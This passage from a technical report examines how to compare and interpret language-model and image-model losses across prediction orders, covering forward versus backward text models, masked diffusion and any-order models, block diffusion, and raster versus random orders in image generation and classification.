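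The theorem and the sparsity explanation are therefore compatible, because the theorem is about the training objective, which favours neither direction, and the sparsity explanation is about how close a model gets to the minimum loss. The measured gaps do conflict with Sahasrabudhe's prediction about learning curves, a prediction the paper did not test.

Later the same month, Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers*, reported a gap on artificial data. The data paired random eight-character strings so that $K$ different source strings led to each target. Predicting the target from the source has a minimum loss of 0, while predicting the source from the target has a minimum of $\ln K$. For a small GPT-2 trained from scratch on 40,000 pairs, the losses above these minimums were:

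| $K$ | Target from source | Source from target | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.60 | 3.60 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 2.07 | 1.16 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 1.57 | 0.90 |

A simpler network without a causal mask had gaps of only 0.22 and 0.11 nats at $K$ = 5 and 8. Sahasrabudhe attributes the difference to causal transformers, but the two tasks were not equally hard. Raising $K$ from 1 to 5 cut the number of different target strings from 40,000 to 8,000, while the number of source strings stayed at 40,000. Adding the minimums back gives losses of 3.60, 3.68 and 3.65 for predicting the source, almost the same at every $K$, so the gap appeared because predicting the target became easier. The two networks also trained for different numbers of passes and at different learning rates, so the experiment is weak evidence that transformers have a built-in bias toward one direction.

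### Code and DNA

Papadopoulos and colleagues left open whether computer code and DNA have a preferred direction. The evidence for code is suggestive but indirect. Yu and colleagues place GitHub and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange among the sources that favor the forward direction. The training data of Yin and colleagues included about 48 billion tokens of code, but they report only one training loss for all of the data.

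On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, the 7-billion-parameter forward model solved 13.41% of the problems and the backward model solved 1.22%. These scores don't measure a difference in loss on code. The backward model received the reversed problem description first and then had to produce the program in reverse, so in normal reading order the program came before its description. In training data, the description more often comes first.

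DNA would make a good control, although none of these comparisons includes it. A DNA molecule has two strands that run in opposite directions, with A always paired with T and C with G. If a dataset contains both strands of every molecule and each letter is one token, reversing every sequence produces the same dataset as swapping A with T and C with G. A model trained from scratch learns equally well whichever symbols stand for the letters, so the forward and backward losses should be equal apart from chance. A consistent gap would indicate a flaw in the experiment. If the dataset has only one strand of each molecule, or if tokens are several letters long, this argument doesn't apply and the losses might differ.

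### Judging neuroscience results

A backward model can have a higher loss without being worse at a task that relies on loss. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (Luo, Ramscar and Love, 2024) compares GPT-2 models of three sizes trained on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers. Some read the text normally and others read it with every character reversed. The paper tests them on BrainBench, a set of 200 pairs of abstracts, each with one genuine abstract and one that experts altered to change the result. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice.

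The backward models had higher perplexity than the forward models at every size, both on held-out papers and on the genuine abstracts. They still chose correctly slightly more often, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). The largest models in both directions did better than human experts.

A backward model can have a higher loss than a forward model and still distinguish a genuine abstract from an altered one equally well, because the choice depends on the difference between the model's losses on the two versions. Suppose a forward model's mean loss is 2.50 nats on the genuine abstract and 2.52 on the altered one, while a backward model's losses are 2.55 and 2.57. The backward model's loss is higher on both versions, but each model's loss is 0.02 nats lower on the genuine abstract.

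The 2024 comparison of perplexities was confounded because each direction had its own tokenizer and the models had no start token. Luo and colleagues corrected both problems in a 2025 experiment. Forward perplexity was still lower, and accuracy again did not differ significantly between directions (p = 0.19).

The original study also found in 2024 that an abstract's difficulty for human experts correlated slightly more with its difficulty for forward models (0.13) than for backward models (0.05). In the corrected experiment, the correlations were 0.12 and 0.10, and the difference was not significant.

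Neither experiment proves that the two directions are equally accurate. With 200 pairs, each model's accuracy has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the test could easily miss a small difference.

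## Comparing losses when a model can predict in any order

The forward and backward models in the previous section each predicted tokens in one fixed order. Other language models can predict tokens in any order, and their published losses are usually averages over many orders. Such an average measures something slightly different from a left-to-right model's loss, even on the same text.

### Two ways to train on every order

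The direct way to build an any-order model is to draw a new random order for each training text and have the model predict the tokens in that order. For "The capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar", it might predict "is" first, with no other tokens visible, and then "capital" from "is" alone. The next token could be anywhere in the text, so the model's input must also include the position to fill.

A masked diffusion model learns by filling in blanks instead. The training program picks a masking rate $t$ at random between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability $t$, and has the model predict all the hidden tokens from the visible ones. It then adds up the losses on the hidden tokens and divides by $t$:

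$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{1}{t}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} -\ln q(x_i \mid \text{visible tokens})\Big]\,dt$$

A masking rate of $t$ hides $tn$ of the $n$ tokens on average, so dividing the summed loss by $t$ weights every rate as if it hid all $n$ tokens. To generate text, the model starts with all tokens hidden and fills them in over several steps.

This loss equals the average loss over all orders. To see why, take one token $i$ and one set of $k$ visible tokens, and compare the weight that each method gives to predicting $i$ from exactly that set. At masking rate $t$, the chance that these $k$ tokens are visible and the other $n-k$ hidden is $(1-t)^k t^{n-k}$. Dividing by $t$ and averaging over all rates gives

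$$\int_0^1 \frac{1}{t}\,(1-t)^k\, t^{\,n-k}\,dt = \frac{k!\,(n-k-1)!}{n!}$$

In a random order, the model makes the same prediction only if those $k$ tokens come first, in any of $k!$ arrangements, followed by $i$ and then by the remaining $n-k-1$ tokens in any arrangement. That is $k!\,(n-k-1)!$ of the $n!$ possible orders, which is the same fraction. In a three-token text, for example, predicting the third token from the first alone has a weight of 1/6 either way, because it happens only in the order 1, 3, 2. Every prediction has the same weight in both losses, so

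$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\Big[\sum_{r=1}^{n} -\ln q(x_{\sigma_r} \mid x_{\sigma_1},\dots,x_{\sigma_{r-1}})\Big]$$

where $\sigma$ is a random order. Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, prove the equality by counting orders in this way. It holds only if the model's prediction depends on nothing but the visible tokens and their positions. A model that also responds to the masking rate, or to the order in which it read the visible tokens, breaks it.

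### Exact losses and upper bounds

In a single order fixed in advance, the losses add up to the exact negative log-probability of the text, for a generator that works in that order. An average over orders is different. If a generator first draws an order at random and then writes in that order, its probability of producing a text $x$ is the average of the probabilities $q(x \mid \sigma)$ over all orders. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

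$$-\ln \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\big[q(x \mid \sigma)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\big[-\ln q(x \mid \sigma)\big] = \mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}(x)$$

Suppose a model gives a text a probability of 0.02 in one order and 0.08 in another. The losses are 3.91 and 2.53 nats, which average 3.22. A generator that picks either order with equal chance produces the text with probability 0.05, so its actual loss is 3.00 nats. The masked diffusion loss, which is the average over orders, would be 0.22 nats too high. The gap disappears if the model gives the text the same probability in every order.

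If the upper bound on an any-order model's loss is below another model's exact loss, the any-order model predicts the text better. If the bound is above the exact loss, the comparison is inconclusive, because the any-order model may be worse or the bound may be loose.

Both cases occur in a set of tests by Xue, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model*. The models have about 350 million parameters, and none trained on the test collections. SEDD is a masked diffusion model, while σ-GPT and the researchers' own AO-GPT are any-order models built like GPT-2. The figures are perplexities:

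| Model | LAMBADA, left to right (exact) | LAMBADA, random orders (bound) | WikiText-103, left to right (exact) | WikiText-103, random orders (bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 35.66 | – | 31.39 | – |
| SEDD | 39.19 | 42.77 | 30.05 | 29.98 |
| σ-GPT | 61.05 | 57.27 | 43.68 | 41.80 |
| AO-GPT | 42.44 | 49.79 | 30.86 | 32.38 |

On WikiText-103, SEDD's bound of 29.98 is already below GPT-2's exact 31.39, so SEDD predicts those articles better however loose the bound is. On LAMBADA, a collection of passages from novels, its bound of 42.77 is above GPT-2's 35.66, which settles nothing. The left-to-right scores do settle it for that order, because both are exact and GPT-2's is lower. (GPT-2 trained on a different web collection from the others, so none of this isolates the effect of order.)

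### What it costs to leave left-to-right order

As with forward and backward models, a difference in total loss between fixed orders reflects how well the models learned those orders. Kim and colleagues measured this by shuffling every training sequence with one fixed permutation and training an ordinary transformer on the result, so each model had only one order to learn. They replaced rotary position embeddings, which favour left-to-right order, with learned ones, and retrained the left-to-right baseline in the same way.

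Some of the permutations were completely random. Others started from left-to-right order and swapped about 205 or about 45 random pairs of tokens in a sequence of 2,048. By a rough calculation, that moves 18% or 4% of the tokens. Even a few swaps affect a larger share of predictions than of tokens, because a token that moves to the far end of the order is missing from the context of its former neighbours.

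For the same amount of computation, models trained on random permutations had a higher loss than left-to-right models. When the permutations were made with fewer swaps, the loss was closer to the left-to-right loss. Kim and colleagues show these results only as curves, but they give figures for a separate test in which a single masked diffusion model with 170 million parameters scored text in three kinds of order. Its loss was 3.171 left to right, 3.212 in lightly shuffled orders and 3.245 in random ones. This test shows how one trained model's errors vary with the order, while the permutation experiment shows how hard each order is to learn.

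Some of the extra difficulty may be computational, as it was for the backward model that had to factor products of primes. Kim and colleagues analyse sequences in which some tokens are random and the rest follow from them by simple rules. Prediction is easy when the random tokens come first. But a masked diffusion model also has to recover the random tokens from a few of the tokens that depend on them. For certain masking rates and under standard conjectures, no efficient algorithm can do this as well as the available information allows.

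Xue and colleagues compared any-order and left-to-right training on web text, using a network of the same design and size as GPT-2 Small. The any-order model's loss fell much more slowly early in training. This may be because the model has to share its parameters among a vast number of orders, or because most of those orders are bad ones for language. A model trained on one fixed random order also learned much more slowly than a left-to-right model. A model trained with a fixed shuffle within successive short blocks of tokens learned at a speed between those two.

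In *Understanding and Accelerating the Training of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations more fully. They trained three kinds of model for a million steps on the One Billion Word benchmark, a large collection of separate sentences from news text. One kind predicted left to right, one used a single random order, and one used a new random order each time. The any-order model learned slightly more slowly at first than the single-random-order models but ended with about the same loss, and the left-to-right model did much better than either. The number of orders therefore seems to matter less than whether the nearby words are visible. When a tenth of a text is visible at random positions, the visible tokens are on average ten places apart, and most of what helps to predict a word lies closer than that.

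### The same total, spread differently

Hong and colleagues also plotted loss against the number of visible tokens, which gives a position curve for a model without a fixed order. The left-to-right model's curve was nearly flat, as expected on separate sentences, where distant context is of little use. The masked diffusion model's loss started at 7.02 nats with no tokens visible and fell steeply as more appeared.

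With every token hidden, the best possible prediction is the frequency of each token in the data. Those frequencies give a loss of 7.02 nats, so the model's loss of 7.02 is the lowest possible and doesn't indicate poor learning. The model had reached this loss after 10,000 of its million training steps. At the other end of the curve, it predicts a token with nearly everything visible on both sides, which a left-to-right model never does. Comparing the two models at the same number of visible tokens is misleading because the conditional entropy differs between them at each point. The masked model would look bad at 5 visible tokens and good at 120.

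Hong and colleagues used the steep curve to find a faster way to train. After the first few thousand steps, the model learns little from texts with almost everything hidden, while texts with almost everything visible add little to what it learns from half-hidden ones. They therefore drew most masking rates from near 0.5, and their model reached the standard model's final validation loss in 1.8 to 3.9 times fewer steps, depending on the dataset.

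When the training loss is taken mostly at middle masking rates, it can't be compared between models, because it is no longer an average over orders or a bound on anything. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by computing both models' validation losses with the standard weights.

### Adding some left-to-right text

An any-order model can also train on a mixture of orders. Xue and colleagues used left-to-right order for 10% of the training examples and random orders for the other 90%. As expected, the model's left-to-right loss fell much faster and ended much lower. Its loss on random orders also improved, which was more surprising because it had trained on fewer of them. The researchers suggest that the left-to-right examples give the model a steadier signal for learning the basic structure of language.

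When Xue and colleagues increased the share of left-to-right text in training, the left-to-right loss fell but the any-order loss rose. This is compatible with the earlier finding if a small share helps any-order prediction and a larger one takes away too much training on other orders, but the best share for any-order prediction is unclear.

The AO-GPT in the table above was trained on this mixture, while σ-GPT was trained on random orders only. The difference between their losses overstates the benefit of the mixture, because AO-GPT also receives the target position in a different way and uses a running average of its parameters, which separately improved its loss.

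### Order as a dial

In block diffusion, the order of prediction becomes freer as the blocks get longer. As *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) explains, the method cuts a text into blocks of equal length and predicts the blocks from left to right, filling in the tokens within each block by masked diffusion. The model predicts strictly left to right if each block is one token long, and is an ordinary masked diffusion model if a single block covers the whole text.

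*Block Diffusion* (2025) reports test perplexities on One Billion Word for several block sizes. The last column converts them to mean loss:

| Model | Perplexity | Exact or bound | Mean loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive transformer | 22.83 | Exact | 3.13 |
| Block diffusion, blocks of 4 | 28.23 | Bound | 3.34 |
| Block diffusion, blocks of 8 | 29.83 | Bound | 3.40 |
| Block diffusion, blocks of 16 | 30.60 | Bound | 3.42 |
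| Full masked diffusion (MDLM) | 31.78 | Bound | 3.46 |

The loss rises with every increase in block size, but unevenly. It is 0.33 nats higher for full masked diffusion than for left-to-right order, and the move from left-to-right order to blocks of four tokens accounts for 0.21 nats of that. Missing nearby tokens could explain much of this. If the model has to fill the last position in a block first, it doesn't yet have the three tokens just before that position, which are usually the most informative.

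The first step also replaces an exact loss with a bound, so some of the 0.21 nats may be slack in the bound. It also changes the training method from one that uses every token in every pass to one that scores only the hidden tokens, which makes the training signal noisier. *Block Diffusion* tunes the range of masking rates for each block size to reduce that noise. The differences between block sizes are easier to interpret because all of those figures are bounds.

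A later hybrid seems to remove the penalty. *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (Karami and Ghodsi, 2026) reports a perplexity of 22.36 on the same benchmark, slightly better than the autoregressive transformer's 22.83. The paper's table lists this figure alongside the block diffusion results without marking which figures are upper bounds.

The hybrid is much closer to a left-to-right model than its place in that table suggests. It trained only in left-to-right order for the first 100,000 steps. The training program then began to shuffle a few tokens, reaching a maximum of 8 in each 128-token sequence by step 300,000. Karami and Ghodsi do not state which order they used for the test. If they tested left to right, 22.36 is an exact loss in the order the model trained on most, and the fair comparison is with 22.83.

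Even that comparison isn't tightly controlled. The baseline comes from earlier work, and half of the hybrid's layers process two versions of the text at once, which increases computation per step by roughly 40 to 50%. The result shows that a model can still predict text with a little shuffling, but not that prediction in arbitrary orders has become as accurate as left-to-right prediction.

### One text, one model, different totals

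If a model's predictions all came from one joint distribution, its total loss on a text would be the same in every prediction order. Yao tested this in June 2026 on LLaDA-2.1-mini, a masked diffusion language model that works through a text in blocks of 32 tokens. The test used 1,000 web texts, each with a 32-token opening as context and a fixed 128-token continuation to score. Only the prediction order changed.

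The mean log-probability was −3.00 nats per token (perplexity 20.1) from left to right and −3.49 (perplexity 32.8) in the worst order, with the other orders in between. Over 128 tokens the difference is about 63 nats, so the model gives the same continuation a probability about $10^{27}$ times higher from left to right than in the worst order.

A two-token example shows why one distribution cannot produce such results. Suppose a model gives the first token a probability of 0.10 and then, with that token visible, gives the second 0.50. The pair then has a probability of 0.05. If the same model predicts the second token first, it assigns that token 0.08 and then the first token 0.40, so the pair has a probability of 0.032. A joint distribution gives the pair only one probability, so the model's predictions are incoherent, meaning that no joint distribution is consistent with all of them.

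Masked training does not ensure that the losses from different orders agree. Each prediction has its own term in the training loss, and the losses from different orders agree only if the model gets every prediction exactly right. Some predictions are harder to learn than others, so the errors differ from one order to another.

To find the worst order, Yao had the program use the known text and, at each step, reveal the open position where the correct token had the lowest probability. A coherent model would have the same total loss even in this order, so the method does not weaken the conclusion that the predictions are incoherent. But the 0.49 nats are close to a worst case, and nobody could follow this order when generating text, because it requires knowing the text in advance. Yao also tried revealing the correct token with the highest probability first, and the total loss was nearly the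 same as for left to right.

The orders varied only within each 32-token block, and the blocks were always predicted from left to right. Shuffling the whole continuation might have produced a wider range of losses. The experiment covers only one small model, so the size of the effect in other masked diffusion models is unknown.

Any-order models with GPT-style attention can also be inconsistent because their predictions can change with the order in which they read the visible tokens, even when the tokens and their positions are the same. This reading order carries no information about the text. Xue and colleagues reduced the loss caused by this sensitivity by averaging AO-GPT's predictions over 64 different reading orders of the same context. Random-order perplexity fell from 49.79 to 44.31 on LAMBADA (0.12 nats per token) and from 32.38 to 28.98 on WikiText-103 (0.11 nats per token).

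Comparisons are also misleading when each order produces its own text. Yao had LLaDA-2.1-mini write continuations and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the tokens it chose. The mean log-probability was −0.566 when the model filled in the position with its most confident prediction first, and −0.631 when it wrote from left to right. However, 11.9% of the tokens in the confidence-first text were end-of-text markers, which are easy to predict, compared with 2.4% in the left-to-right text. Without these markers, the mean was slightly higher for left-to-right order, at −0.644 compared with −0.649.

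### The case for many orders

Hong and colleagues cite earlier estimates that masked diffusion models, which train on many orders, need about 16 times as much computation as autoregressive models to reach the same validation loss. Those estimates matter most when new training text is plentiful. When it is scarce and models reread the same text, a left-to-right model gets the same prediction problems on every pass and eventually starts to memorize the answers, while an any-order model gets different problems each time.

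Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025). They trained autoregressive and masked diffusion models of many sizes on 25 to 100 million distinct tokens of web text, repeating the data for up to hundreds of passes. Repeated text was almost as useful as new text for about 4 passes in autoregressive models and about 100 in masked diffusion models. The autoregressive models had lower validation loss when trained with little computation, but the masked diffusion models had lower loss when trained with enough.

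The masked diffusion models' losses were upper bounds, while the autoregressive models' losses were exact, so the diffusion models' real advantage was at least as large as reported. But the comparison depends on how well the autoregressive models were protected from overfitting, since other ways of discouraging memorization might also help them learn more from repeated text.

Being able to predict in any order can also help when the best order differs from one example to the next. Kim and colleagues trained a masked diffusion model with 6 million parameters on Sudoku puzzles. It solved 6.88% of them when it filled in cells in random order, and 89.49% when it always chose the cell with the largest gap in probability between its two most likely digits. An autoregressive model with 42 million parameters solved 9.73%, or 87.18% if its training included a good solving order for each puzzle. The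 masked model's average loss over random orders would have been a poor guide to how well it could do with a good order, because that average includes the hard predictions that a good order avoids.

### A procedure for a fair comparison

1. **Fix the text.** Use the same documents, tokenizer and opening context for every model, and score exactly the same tokens. Never compare losses on texts that the models wrote themselves.
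2. **Match the training.** To isolate the effect of order, use the same architecture and data, and compare the models at several amounts of computation, since any-order models start slowly. Report the number of distinct training tokens and the number of passes over them. If the data repeat, tune each model's protection against overfitting separately and take its best validation loss.
3. **Score every model from left to right.** This gives an exact loss for each of them in the same order. A GPT-style any-order model needs only one forward pass per text, but a model with attention in both directions needs one per token, so a sample of documents may have to do.
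4. **Score the any-order models in random orders too.** Draw the orders in advance and use the same ones for each model. Average the losses with the standard weights, whatever weights the training used, and label the result an upper bound.
5. **Respect the direction of the bound.** A bound below another model's exact loss shows better prediction. A bound above it is inconclusive, and the left-to-right scores are then the better evidence. Two bounds can be compared only with caution, because one may be looser than the other.
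6. **Report the spread across orders.** Give the loss on the same texts in left-to-right, right-to-left and random orders, and state whether the orders covered the whole text or only blocks of it. If the program used the correct answer to choose an order, report that result separately as a test of coherence.

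## Reading loss in image models

Unlike text, an image has no conventional reading order. The designers of an autoregressive image model have to choose both the tokens and their order, and these choices affect what the loss on an early or late token measures.

### Turning an image into a sequence

The simplest tokens are pixel values. Henighan and colleagues shrank about 100 million web images to 32 × 32 pixels or fewer and described each pixel with three numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue, so a 32 × 32 image has 3,072 tokens.

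Larger images would make very long sequences, so most recent models predict patch codes instead of pixels, as Tian, Jiang and colleagues explain in *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024). An encoder network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. A quantizer replaces each vector with the closest entry in a learned codebook, and the autoregressive model predicts the index numbers of those entries. A decoder network turns the codes back into an image. If each code stands for a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, a 256 × 256 image has 256 tokens.

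Losses on different encodings are not comparable. Henighan and colleagues estimated the entropy of the same images in five forms:

| Encoding | Tokens per image | Nats per token | Nats per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 pixels | 192 | 3.13 | 602 |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 768 | 2.64 | 2,026 |
| 32 × 32 pixels | 3,072 | 2.21 | 6,806 |
| 64 × 64 pixels as 16 × 16 codes | 256 | 4.09 | 1,047 |
| 64 × 64 pixels as 32 × 32 codes | 1,024 | 3.17 | 3,246 |

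Entropy per pixel value falls as resolution rises, because neighbouring pixels become more alike. A 64 × 64 image encoded as 256 codes has about half the entropy of the same image at 16 × 16 pixels, because the codes discard fine detail.

*Locally Masked Convolution for Autoregressive Models* (Jain, Abbeel and Pathak, 2020) points out that spatial data have no clear natural order. Raster order, row by row from the top, is mostly a convention, though it has done well in tests. *Randomized Autoregressive Visual Generation* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2024) compared six orders, including spirals and a zigzag through nested squares, using Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better. Raster order scored 2.18 and the others scored between 2.29 and 2.50.

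A model can do badly in an order it has not trained on. Jain and colleagues trained a model on orders that run along each row of pixels in alternating directions. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, its loss was 2.93 bits per colour value in such an order and 3.75 in raster order. The extra 28% is all divergence, because the model and the photographs were the same in both cases.

The order also determines what a region's loss is conditional on. The same model's loss on the top halves of these photographs was 2.93 bits per colour value when it predicted them first and 2.77 when it already had the bottom halves as context. The difference adds up to about 250 bits over half an image.

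### Where the loss is highest

In 2020, Henighan and colleagues mapped the mean loss at each pixel of an image. Loss was highest on the first pixels and near the centre of the image, and the very first pixel had by far the highest loss. Loss per token in text and per frame in video fell towards a constant as a power law in position, but loss per pixel in images did not.

Later frames of a video come with more views of the same scene, so more context nearly always helps. In an image, each position in raster order is also a fixed place in the picture. The 528th pixel of a 32 × 32 image is at the centre, where photographers tend to put their subject. If the rows above show only sky, the subject is hard to predict even with 527 pixels in the context. Loss can therefore rise in the middle of the position curve even when the model is still using its context.

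In *Spanning Tree Autoregressive Visual Generation*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of a token's position in the image from the effect of generation order by running models on each image in 30 different orders. They used images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and measured the entropy of the model's predictions, which is the average loss the model would have if its probabilities were right. Entropy was higher near the centre of the image than at the edges, and it rose steeply with distance from the nearest visible token.

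The distance from a token to the nearest visible tokens helps explain why different orders give different curves. In raster order, nearly every token after the first row has visible neighbours above it and to its left, and Lee and colleagues found a roughly level curve. In random orders, entropy started high and dropped quickly in the second half of the sequence. When a tenth of a 16 × 16 grid is visible at random positions, about two-thirds of tokens away from the edges have no visible token directly above, below or beside them. When half the grid is visible, that share falls to about one in sixteen.

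### Which tokens identify the class

Low loss on late tokens can come from copying the look of adjacent patches, without any idea of what the picture shows. Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026), in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, provide a way to examine this. They used models that generate images of a requested class, with the class label as part of the context, and turned them into classifiers. The classifier scores the same image once with each label and picks the label that gives the lowest total loss:

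$$\hat{c} = \arg\min_{c} \sum_{n=1}^{N} -\ln q(x_n \mid x_{<n}, c)$$

Choosing the label with the lowest total loss assumes that all classes are equally likely beforehand. Suppose a photograph of a husky has a total loss of 1,812 nats with the label "husky" and 1,815 with "wolf". The classifier picks "husky" because its loss is 3 nats lower. The loss from anything equally hard to predict under both labels cancels out.

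The total loss is a sum over tokens, so an image can also be classified from a single token's loss. Sudakov and colleagues calculated the accuracy of this method for an any-order model with 256 tokens per image, averaging over 20 random orders. Across 30,000 images, accuracy rose until about 70 tokens were visible, then declined.

They hypothesize that 50 to 80 scattered tokens show only the general content of the image, so the model has to supply the details that define the class, and the label helps it do so. For later tokens, the model can rely on visible neighbours instead. When 70 of the 256 tokens are visible, a token away from the edges has on average 1.1 of its four closest neighbours visible, and when 200 are visible it has 3.1. In the photograph of the husky, a patch of fur surrounded by visible fur is easy to predict under either label.

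Leaving the last predictions out of the total reduced accuracy less than leaving out the first ones, which fits this account. But how much the late tokens contributed depended on the tokenizer. With a codebook of 1,024 entries, accuracy was highest when the classifier used only about the first 200 tokens, while with 16,384 entries it needed all 256.

The chain rule gives another possible reason for the decline. Once the visible tokens have made the class obvious, a perfect predictor gains nothing from being told the label. Leaving a solid block of the image until last could separate the two explanations. The first tokens predicted deep inside the block would have many visible tokens to draw on but none nearby. If their accuracy stayed high, neighbours would be the better explanation.

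Position also mattered in a test on 1,000 images, where tokens near the centre identified the class more accurately than those at the edges, probably because ImageNet's objects are usually in the middle. The central region, where image models' predictions tend to be worst, is therefore also the most informative about the class.

### One order or twenty

Sudakov and colleagues trained two models with the same design and settings, one on raster order and one on random orders, and measured how often each picked the right class. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of ImageNet's objects, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because other classifiers got them wrong.

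| Orders used for scoring | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raster (separate model) | 0.701 | 0.351 | 0.301 | 0.174 |
| 1 random order | 0.670 | 0.351 | 0.289 | 0.110 |
| 2 random orders | 0.726 | 0.402 | 0.343 | 0.127 |
| 5 random orders | 0.759 | 0.444 | 0.383 | 0.140 |
| 10 random orders | 0.768 | 0.459 | 0.392 | 0.144 |
| 20 random orders | 0.769 | 0.469 | 0.409 | 0.146 |

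The figures for raster order (0.701) and one random order (0.670) come from two separately trained models, each of which reads the image once per label. The difference includes both the disadvantage of having to learn many orders and any advantage of raster order itself. Sudakov and colleagues attribute it to the model's limited capacity to fit arbitrary orders as well as it fits a single one.

Averaging over 20 random orders instead of using one raises accuracy by 9.9 percentage points, from 0.670 to 0.769, but takes 20 times the computation. The model's weights are the same in both cases, so this comparison isolates the effect of averaging. Comparing raster order with 20 random orders shows which complete method classifies better, but the two methods differ in both training and the number of readings.

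The ImageNet figures come from a sample of 2,000 images, so each has a standard error of about one percentage point, and the difference between 10 and 20 orders is within sampling error. The raster model did best on ImageNet-A, although the paper's text reports an advantage for averaging on every test set.

Sudakov and colleagues think that a single order makes the classifier rely on a few parts of the object, while averaging over orders brings in more of the image. But averaging can help only because the model's total loss differs between orders, whereas a coherent model would give the same total for every order. The gain therefore depends on the errors that cause these differences partly canceling in the average.

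The classifier's accuracy also depends on how it averages over orders. In a larger model with 20 orders, averaging the log-probabilities gave an accuracy of 0.813, while averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm gave only 0.760. The second method should come closer to the true log-probability of the image, since the first gives only a lower bound, as the previous section explained. The researchers suggest that the bound works better because the model was trained on it.

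Averaging an image's probability over generation orders can let one order determine the result. Suppose an image has a log-probability of −1,500 nats in one order and −1,530 in another. The average of the two probabilities is almost exactly half the larger one, so its logarithm is −1,500.7 and the second order has almost no influence. The average of the log-probabilities is −1,515, and both orders contribute equally to it.

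The larger model beat the best diffusion classifier in the comparison (0.772) and came close to DINOv2 (0.827), a leading image-recognition model that does not generate images. It also ran up to 25 times faster than the diffusion classifiers, which typically need hundreds of passes per label.

### Coarse-to-fine orders

Some models predict a rough version of the whole image first and then refine it, so early and late predictions no longer correspond to different parts of the picture. In next-scale prediction, introduced by Tian and colleagues, the tokenizer represents a 256 × 256 image as ten grids of codes, from a single code up to 16 × 16. Each grid encodes what the coarser ones leave out. The model predicts one whole grid at a time, given all the coarser grids.

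Loss on the first grids mostly reflects uncertainty about overall colour and layout. Loss on the last grid reflects uncertainty about detail, given a slightly blurred version of the same image. The model now fills in local detail using the blurred version of each patch rather than the neighbouring patch.

The loss averaged over all tokens mostly measures how well the model predicts fine detail. Of the 680 codes in the ten grids, 55 are in the first five grids and 425 are in the last two. Tian and colleagues fitted separate curves to the loss on the last grid and to the average over all grids. In these fits, doubling the model's size lowers loss by about 15% on the last grid and 13% overall, so loss on the coarser grids seems to fall more slowly as models grow.

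Loss on a grid also includes a penalty that a token-by-token model avoids, because a grid model predicts all the codes at once without seeing their neighbours. If two neighbouring codes always match and are equally likely to be A or B, the grid model does best by giving A and B a probability of one half at each position, for a total loss of 1.39 nats. A model that predicted the codes in turn would have a total loss of 0.69 nats.

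*DetailFlow* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) went further and dropped the grid. Its tokenizer turns a 256 × 256 image into a sequence of 128 tokens, none of which corresponds to a particular location in the image. During some of its training, the tokenizer had to reconstruct a smaller version of the image from only the first part of the sequence. The target size grew with the number of tokens, reaching about 88 pixels a side at 32 tokens and 165 at 64. This pushed global structure into the early tokens and detail into the later ones.

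Liu and colleagues checked the result by corrupting groups of tokens. Errors in the earliest groups damaged the reconstruction most, and later tokens could repair little of the damage. The coarse-to-fine training also improved the FID of generated images from 3.66 to 3.33.

With such a tokenizer, a position curve depends on the tokenizer as well as the model. If the designers encode more information in the first ten tokens, the conditional entropy of those tokens rises, and so does any model's loss on them. Curves from two tokenizers therefore can't be used to tell which model has better prior knowledge of images.

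Total loss can be a poor guide to content even when a model predicts global structure first. When Sudakov and colleagues used next-scale models as classifiers, the models reached accuracies of 0.656 and 0.630, below the raster model's 0.701. The models had different tokenizers, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of order. But in next-scale prediction, most of the total loss still came from fine detail, even though the model predicted it last.

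### The case for raster order

The success of averaging over random orders does not mean that a model learns more about images from random orders. In *Denoising Autoregressive Representation Learning*, Li, Bornschein and Chen (2024) trained models to predict image patches in various orders, then fine-tuned them to classify ImageNet photographs. Accuracy after fine-tuning measures how useful a model's internal representations are.

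Raster order gave 83.3% accuracy. Working through the image in square blocks, with raster order inside each block, gave 83.3% or 83.4%. Taking one patch from each block in turn, which keeps successive patches far apart, gave 82.6% to 83.0%. In a separate comparison, a model trained on random orders took longer to match a raster model and never surpassed it.

These models minimized the squared error of pixel values, so their training loss is not a per-token loss in this report's sense. Li and colleagues also studied a different question from Sudakov and colleagues, who kept the model fixed and changed how many orders it used to score an image. Li and colleagues changed the order only in pretraining and gave the fine-tuned classifier the whole image at once.

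Lee and colleagues found some evidence against raster order in a smaller test on CIFAR-100. They trained one model on orders that start in a random corner and spread to adjacent patches. A simple classifier did better using this model's internal activations than using those of a raster model. But the raster model had started to overfit, which was a particular risk with such a small dataset and might explain the difference.

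Results for generated images are mixed as well. With equal computation, Lee and colleagues obtained an FID of 2.04 with raster order, 2.24 with their spreading orders and 3.57 with random orders. Yu and colleagues found almost no difference between raster order (3.08) and random order (3.01). Their best result, the 2.18 reported above, came from starting with random orders and gradually switching to raster.

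### Semantic content in small loss differences

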